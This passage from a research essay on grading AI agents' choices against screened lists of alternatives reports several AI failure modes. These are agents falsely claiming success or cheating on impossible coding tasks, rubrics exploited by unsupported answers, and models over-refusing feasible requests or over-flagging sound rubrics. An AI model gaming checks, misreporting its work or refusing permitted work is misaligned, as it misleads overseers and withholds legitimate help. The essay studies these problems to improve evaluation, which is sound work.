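An alternative may be feasible and still work less well than the reviewer expects. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. Other experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then rated the finished projects.

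On a ten-point scale, the average effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.0 on paper to 4.1 after they were carried out. The human ideas scored 4.8 both times. The AI ideas therefore went from clearly ahead to slightly behind, although the final difference could be due to chance.

This is stronger evidence about value than about feasibility. Si and colleagues had limited the ideas to projects that people could finish within three months, and only one assigned idea proved too vague to carry out. Reviewers didn't rate feasibility again afterwards. Some of the original reviewers said they had assumed the experiments would succeed, much as the values in the late-gift table rest on the assumption that the agent can carry out each alternative. We should therefore expect a language model's list of alternatives to contain feasible entries with inflated values. The experts' initial ratings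 of human ideas held up well after the ideas were carried out, so people don't simply overrate every idea on paper.

Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers switched to automatic evaluation to save time and money. They didn't make this change to any of the human ideas. In one case, the switch removed a planned study with native speakers that a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. A grader that checks only whether an alternative's main action is feasible will overvalue plans like these.

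### From agents to graders

Tests of agents probably exaggerate how often a grader would wrongly keep an alternative. An agent has been told to finish a task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that chat training encourages models to fill gaps with plausible inventions. A grader only needs to check one alternative, not finish the task. In the late-gift case, it can look through the agent's tools and see that none books couriers.

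Other differences make the grader's job harder. The models in FeasiGen were given the full list of tools, but a grader may have to work out the agent's limits from several systems. A grader that wrongly assumes a tool exists also won't get the error message that an agent would get from calling it. FeasiGen covers only missing tools, and *MIRAGE-Bench* mostly covers missing fields, columns and products. Neither shows how well a model can tell that a plan needs 16 minutes when the agent has 15, or that the agent had no way to know which store had the gift.

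The yes-or-no scores also don't separate two kinds of error, keeping an infeasible alternative and dropping a feasible one. Suppose two graders each judge 100 alternatives, 50 of them feasible, and each gets 75 right. One might keep all 50 feasible alternatives and 25 infeasible ones, while the other might drop all 50 infeasible alternatives and 25 feasible ones. They are equally accurate, but the grades they produce would be wrong in opposite directions.

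A direct test would use alternatives whose feasibility is already known, ideally from replays, because a replay is stronger evidence than a judgment on paper. Half would have run successfully from the restored state, and a named limit would have blocked the rest. The grader would see the constraint record and one alternative at a time, but not the result. Researchers would report how many infeasible alternatives the grader kept and how many feasible ones it dropped, separately for permissions, tools, time, budget and information. With 100 infeasible alternatives of one kind, a measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. None of the studies here has run such a test, so evaluators who want to screen with a language model should first test it on a sample of their own cases.

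## What do screening errors do to the grade, and how strict should the screen be?

Three reviewers can give the late-gift agent three different shortfalls for the same $50 credit, worth 40. One grades it against the full list without screening. Another applies the checks described so far. A third wants to be certain of every entry, so this reviewer drops anything that needs another person's consent or a search for more information. (The routine stock check before an order doesn't count as a search.)

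| Screen | Best entry left | Shortfall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, book an express courier (90) | 50 | 15 too high |
| Correct | F, ask the supervisor (75) | 35 | None |
| Too strict | G, send the substitute (65) | 25 | 10 too low |

The strict reviewer removes F, because it needs the supervisor's consent, and the reworded E, because it needs a search of the stores. The one entry left is certainly feasible, but a developer who relied on this list would train the agent to send substitutes and never find out that asking for help was worth 10 points more. With the unscreened list, the developer would instead try to work out why the agent hadn't used a tool it didn't have.

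### When to keep a doubtful entry

Sometimes the reviewer can't tell from the records whether an option was feasible. Suppose again that the agent could have booked a courier on a public website, but nobody can find the rules on whether it was allowed to buy services online. The booking would be worth 90. The reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rules allowed it. The best confirmed entry is F, worth 75.

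Let *v* be the value of the doubtful entry, *m* the value of the best confirmed entry, and *p* the chance that the doubtful entry was feasible. If *v* is greater than *m*, the reviewer can make two mistakes:

- Keeping the entry when it was infeasible makes the shortfall too high by *v* − *m*.
- Dropping the entry when it was feasible makes the shortfall too low by *v* − *m*.

Both mistakes are worth 15 points here, but they may not be equally harmful. Let *c*₁ be the cost of each point of overcharging and *c*₂ the cost of each point of undercharging. The expected costs are:

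keeping: (1 − *p*) × *c*₁ × (*v* − *m*)

dropping: *p* × *c*₂ × (*v* − *m*)

The reviewer should keep the entry if keeping costs less than dropping. Since *v* − *m* appears on both sides, it cancels, and the rule is to keep the entry if

*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If overcharging and undercharging are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the reviewer should drop the website booking. If undercharging is three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the reviewer should keep it.

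How much weight each kind of error deserves depends on what the grade is for. A retailer that fines its software supplier for bad decisions should worry about overcharging. A team deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised should worry more about undercharging, because a low shortfall could hide a habit of never asking for help. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing any grades, to avoid being tempted to pick the threshold that gives the preferred result.

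The gap between *v* and *m* doesn't affect the threshold, but it shows which doubts are worth resolving. Dropping the website booking gives an expected error of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points, while dropping an entry worth 76 with an even chance of being feasible gives only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. A reviewer with time for one more check should therefore use it on the booking and look for the purchasing rules.

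The rule needs to change when several entries are doubtful. Suppose the list also has an entry worth 85 with a 40% chance of being feasible, independently of the website booking. Both chances are below 50%, so a reviewer who considered the entries one at a time would drop both. But the chance that at least one was feasible is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, so the agent probably had an option worth at least 85. The reviewer should grade against the highest value that the best feasible option has an above-threshold probability of reaching. Here that value is 85, so the shortfall is 45.

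### Checking from the top down

If *v* is no greater than *m*, the doubtful entry can't change the shortfall, whether or not it was feasible, so checking from the top down works as a shortcut. The agent's own action also counts as a confirmed entry if it broke no rule, so in the late-gift case the reviewer never needs to check anything worth less than 40.

The shortcut doesn't suit a grade that counts how many better options the agent missed. The correct count for the late gift is three: asking the supervisor, checking the stores and sending the substitute. The unscreened list gives seven and the strict list gives one. A reviewer who stopped checking at F would also count only one. For this kind of grade, the reviewer has to check every entry worth more than the agent's choice.

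The shortcut also fails if the grade compares the agent's choice with the average alternative, or if developers plan to use the whole list to teach the agent what it could have done.

### How errors add up

A screen that is usually right can still give many wrong grades. Suppose a list has ten infeasible entries worth more than *m*, and each has a 6% chance of passing the screen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

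1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

so 46% of such lists will produce a shortfall that is too high. With 30 infeasible entries, the figure is 84%. To bring it down to 5% for ten entries, the screen would have to pass only about one infeasible entry in 200.

Longer lists therefore tend to give harsher grades. If one evaluator writes down seven alternatives and another asks a language model for 100, their grades won't be comparable even if they use the same screen. The second evaluator needs a stricter screen, at least for the entries with the highest values.

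Wrongly dropping a feasible entry usually distorts the grade less than wrongly passing an infeasible one, because the next-best feasible entry takes its place. If the screen drops F, the best remaining entry is the reworded E, worth 73, and the shortfall shrinks by only 2 points. The late-gift list originally had four infeasible entries worth more than F. If each had a 6% chance of passing, the screen would overstate the shortfall by about 1.9 points on average, whereas a 6% chance of dropping each feasible entry would understate it by about 0.15 points.

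This protection disappears when errors have a common cause. The strict reviewer's rule removes F and E together, so the shortfall drops by 10 points instead of 2. A reviewer who misreads the courier's cut-off by several hours could likewise pass several infeasible entries at once. Shared errors also recur across cases, so averaging over many decisions won't remove them.

An entry that passes the screen may still be more likely infeasible than feasible. Suppose that only one in five high-valued proposals is feasible, and that a language model passes 90% of the feasible ones and 25% of the infeasible ones. For comparison, the best model that Cheng and colleagues tested carried on with 23.5% of impossible tasks. Out of 100 proposals, the model will pass 18 feasible and 20 infeasible ones, so an entry that passes has a 47% chance of being feasible. If keeping an infeasible entry is as bad as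 dropping a feasible one, the reviewer should drop the entry unless another check confirms that it is feasible.

### Scoring rules that demand the impossible

The closest evidence on wrongly kept alternatives comes from *rubrics*, lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric can include a criterion that no honest answer could meet, much as a reference set can include an action the agent couldn't take.

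Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote 169 tasks in which the question asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents give no such figure. The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Nobody tells it that the task is impossible.
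2. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to get the highest possible score.
3. A third model scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. A verifier checks whether the designed answer makes claims that the documents don't support.

A rubric fails if an unsupported answer scores at least as well as the honest one. Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks, and the writers' failure rates ranged from 8% to 26%. In the ivermectin task, one rubric gave full marks on one criterion for a probability of 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never worked. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that said the documents gave no probability scored 36.

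On 45 especially hard tasks, the generated rubrics failed between 36% and 98% of the time, while rubrics based on a list of what the documents did and didn't support never failed. This comparison is partly circular, because the verifier used the same list. The failure rates also depend heavily on the verifier. With the rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, one verifying model flagged failures in 33% of the hard tasks, and two others flagged them in 67% and 76%. The study shows that rubrics with impossible demands can reward made-up answers, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

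More detailed criteria didn't reliably help. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven rubric writers failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show a dishonest writer which unsupported claims to make. A reference set could have the same effect. If "book an express courier" is on the list and the grader reads only the agent's final message, an agent that falsely claims to have booked one will appear to have earned 90 points.

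The damage was much smaller when nobody was trying to exploit the rubric. In a test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest in 13 tasks, and the top-scoring answer was honest in all 13. The sample is small, and training selects for high rubric scores more strongly than choosing among five answers does.

### Whose fault is a low score?

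When an agent fails to meet a criterion, the evaluator can ask whether the agent or the criterion was at fault. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, do this for office tasks that a language model creates, each with about 42 criteria. A separate agent attempts the task, and the system assigns each unmet criterion to one or more causes:

- the *agent*, if it failed to meet a reasonable requirement;
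- the *rubric*, if the criterion is too strict, conflicts with the files or misreads the request;
- the *task*, if it contradicts itself, for example by referring to information that the files don't contain.

The first versions of the tasks averaged 1.66 criteria with rubric faults and 0.92 with task faults, or about 6% of all criteria. The system then repaired and retested the tasks, and after three rounds it found no such faults.

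Zero faults is a limited result because the system discards any task that it can't repair in three rounds. The same language model, GLM-5.2, creates the tasks, attempts them and diagnoses the failures. If it wrongly attributes a failure to the agent, the bad criterion stays. It checks only the criteria that the agent failed, so it could also miss an impossible criterion that the agent appeared to meet by making something up.

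A reviewer can still use this kind of sorting when a shortfall looks surprisingly high. The agent may have chosen badly, or the reference set may contain something the agent couldn't do.

Impossible demands can go unnoticed for a long time in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. An agent reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then determine whether it succeeded. Expert engineers had already checked the problems for unfair tests, but *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each one.

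In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular implementation details that the description didn't mention. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", so an agent that fixed the problem with a function of any other name would still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others. Together, these unstated requirements affected about 75 problems, or 15% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit covered only problems that the model often failed.

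Hidden demands can also change which agent looks best. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's later release notes. An equally good programming model without that memory could have scored lower.

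The company then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but a later audit found hidden requirements there too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

An unstated requirement can be fair if the agent could reasonably have inferred it. The reviewers in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguished details an agent could reasonably infer, for example by reading nearby code, from details it had no way to know. A reviewer of the late-gift case likewise has to distinguish a store the agent could have looked up from one it had no way to identify.

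### What training on impossible demands teaches

Suppose a developer trains the late-gift agent on its shortfalls, and the courier booking stays on the list by mistake. The shortfall is then 15 points too high whatever the agent does. It is 50 instead of 35 for giving the credit, and 15 instead of zero for asking the supervisor. Asking remains better by 35 points, so a training method that compares several attempts at the same case will still favour it.

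Leaving an impossible option on the list does more harm if the agent can appear to have carried it out. An agent that falsely reports a courier booking may get a better grade than one that honestly asks for help. The mistake also does harm if the impossible option is the best on the list and the developer uses it as a model answer, because the agent will learn to attempt something it can't do.

None of the studies here trains agents on shortfalls with infeasible entries, but several look at a related problem, training that never rewards an agent for saying a task is impossible.

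Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small language models on about 40,000 solvable maths problems. With every question, they told the model to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned zero, so guessing always did at least as well as admitting ignorance. After training, the models said "I don't know" to at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test.

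Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, three of the models gave that answer on 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems. The smallest model hardly changed, giving it on 1%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most five percentage points on four of the five test sets, and by three to ten points on the fifth, which had only 40 problems.

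Agents that use tools seem to have a similar problem. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a small model on simple map searches and calculations, and then changed the tools and the tasks. Agents trained by reward tended not to recognize the limits of what they could do, which the researchers blame on rewards designed as if every task had a solution. Such agents waste resources even if they never invent an answer. Cheng and colleagues found that continuing an impossible task used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

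Impossible tasks can also lead an agent to cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used ordinary stories to find, inside three language models, a pattern of activity that represents a task going badly. On impossible or very difficult coding tasks, this activity rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the model read failed tests as passes. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the activity was no higher before cheating than before an honest failure, so it may reflect difficulty more than an intention to cheat.

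These results are a reason to give a high weight to overcharging when the grades will be used for training and the agent can fake success. The results matter less if the grader checks what actually happened.

### The cost of an over-strict list

An over-strict list can remove the reward for a good choice. Suppose G is the best entry left, and the agent asks the supervisor. Asking is worth 75, more than anything on the list, so an evaluator who never reports a negative shortfall will give it a shortfall of zero. An agent that sends the substitute also gets zero. On the correct list, the substitute would have a shortfall of 10, and training would favour asking.

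A partial remedy is to add every action within the agent's limits that other copies of it have carried out in the same situation. If one copy asked the supervisor, asking should be on the list for all of them.

There is less evidence on over-strictness than on impossible demands, but some of it suggests that telling a model to be more careful isn't enough. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested how models that can both understand and edit images responded to a reminder that they could refuse impossible requests. The four models whose refusals rose most also refused between 17.6% and 35.6% of the *feasible* requests. Another model refused 21.3% of the feasible requests and only 16% of the infeasible ones. A reviewer who adds "reject anything infeasible" to a language model's instructions may get more rejections without better judgment.

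Models may also find faults that aren't there. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of 60 expert-written rubrics and 480 deliberately damaged copies, and asked it to name the fault in each or say there was none. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of the undamaged rubrics may have had real faults, since experts make mistakes too, but a screener that reported faults this often would drop many feasible alternatives.

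Qin and colleagues also checked for excessive caution, using 48 answerable tasks. The rubrics ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer in all 144 comparisons. But the crude rubric that rewards decisive answers passed the same kind of check, so the check can detect only extreme cases of excessive caution.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a government agency chooses a policy, it has to explain why it rejected certain alternatives. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that courts limit this duty to "significant and viable" alternatives, because answering every imaginable proposal would bring government to a halt.

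But an agency can also consider too little. In 2020, the Supreme Court overturned the Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected some immigrants from deportation and gave them certain benefits. The administration's reasons applied only to the benefits, and it hadn't considered ending those while keeping the protection. A reviewer can make the same mistake by screening out the full search of the returns log without asking whether a shorter search was possible.

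*Responding to Alternatives* argues that an agency should be able to reject a whole category of alternatives if it gives a reason that applies to all of them. For example, "the agent had no booking tool" is a good reason to drop every plan that requires that tool. "This plan needs someone's consent" is not a good reason to drop a plan, because the agent could have asked for consent. The article also suggests that failing to discuss an alternative can be harmless if that alternative was illegal. A reviewer who drops the $300 refund without giving a reason has kept a poor record, but the grade is still right because of the refund limit.

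### Three ways to use the result

After screening, an evaluator can handle the remaining doubt about feasibility in three ways. The table applies each one to the website booking, which is worth 90 and has a 30% chance of being feasible. F is confirmed feasible and is worth 75.

| Method | Treatment of the booking | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Dropped, because 30% is below a 50% threshold | 35 |
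| Weighting by probability | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 35 | 39.5 |
| Three-way sort | Unresolved | 35 without it, 50 with it |

A *hard filter* keeps or drops each entry. It is simple, and the threshold rule keeps the expected loss from error low in each case, but its errors don't cancel out over many cases. If 100 decisions each had a 30% doubt like this one, the true shortfall would be 50 in about 30 of them and 35 in the other 70. The true average would be 39.5, but the filter would give 35 every time.

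*Weighting by probability* gets this average right. If there are several doubtful entries, the evaluator starts at the top and weights each by the chance that it is feasible and nothing above it is. With the second doubtful entry from earlier, worth 85 and 40% likely to be feasible, the expected value of the best option is

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 85 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 75 = 82.3

and the shortfall is 42.3.

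The average is right only if the probabilities are. An evaluator can test them by replaying a sample of doubtful entries and checking whether about 30% of those rated at 30% turn out to be feasible. A weighted shortfall is also hard to explain to the person responsible for the agent. The true shortfall for the website booking is either 35 or 50, and that person can't tell from a weighted figure of 39.5 which it is or why.

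A *three-way sort* puts each entry into one of these groups:

- *Confirmed* entries have a witness that fits the constraint record, or have run successfully in a replay under the original limits.
- *Ruled-out* entries have a named limit that blocks them.
- *Unresolved* entries have neither.

The evaluator then reports the shortfall with and without the unresolved entries and says which fact is missing, for example "35, or 50 if the agent was allowed to buy services online." Someone who knows the purchasing rules can immediately tell which figure is correct.

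The range may also be enough to compare two agents. If one agent's average shortfall is between 35 and 50 and another's is between 10 and 20 on the same cases, the second agent chose better, whichever doubtful entries turn out to be feasible. If the ranges overlap, the evaluator knows which entries to investigate.

A reviewer could misuse this method by marking every difficult entry "unresolved", which would make the range too wide to be useful. Reporting how many unresolved entries could change the shortfall makes this misuse easy to spot. Another limitation is that training needs a single number, not a range.

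The three-way sort is best for reports on individual decisions because it shows what the reviewer doesn't know. Weighting suits averages and training if the evaluator has tested the probabilities. A hard filter is reasonable when few doubts remain or when the evaluator has to give a pass or fail. These recommendations rest on the arithmetic, not on an experiment comparing the methods.

### Two kinds of doubt

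The 40% chance that the supervisor agrees and the 30% chance that the agent could buy services online belong in different parts of the calculation. The agent couldn't know what the supervisor would say, so the 40% is part of the value of asking. The 30% reflects only the grader's doubt, because the grader can't find the rules but the agent could have read them in its instructions.

Mistaking either one for the other can distort the grade. A reviewer who applies the 50% threshold to the supervisor's answer will drop F because asking usually fails. That lowers the shortfall from 35 to 33, or to 25 if the agent had no way to check the stores. A reviewer who treats the website booking as a gamble, with the substitute as a fallback, will value it at 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 65 = 72.5. This is less than F's 75, so the booking seems not to matter, although the true shortfall may be 50.

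The reviewer can tell the two kinds of doubt apart by asking whether the agent faced the same doubt when it chose. If the agent did, the doubt belongs in the option's value. If only the grader has the doubt, it belongs in the chance that the option was feasible.

An entry can involve both. Suppose the records leave a 20% chance that the agent's messaging tool was missing from its list that day. The agent would have known whether it had the tool, so F is still worth 75 and has an 80% chance of being feasible. The next-best entry, the search of the stores, is worth 73, so the evaluator would report a shortfall of 33 without F and 35 with it.
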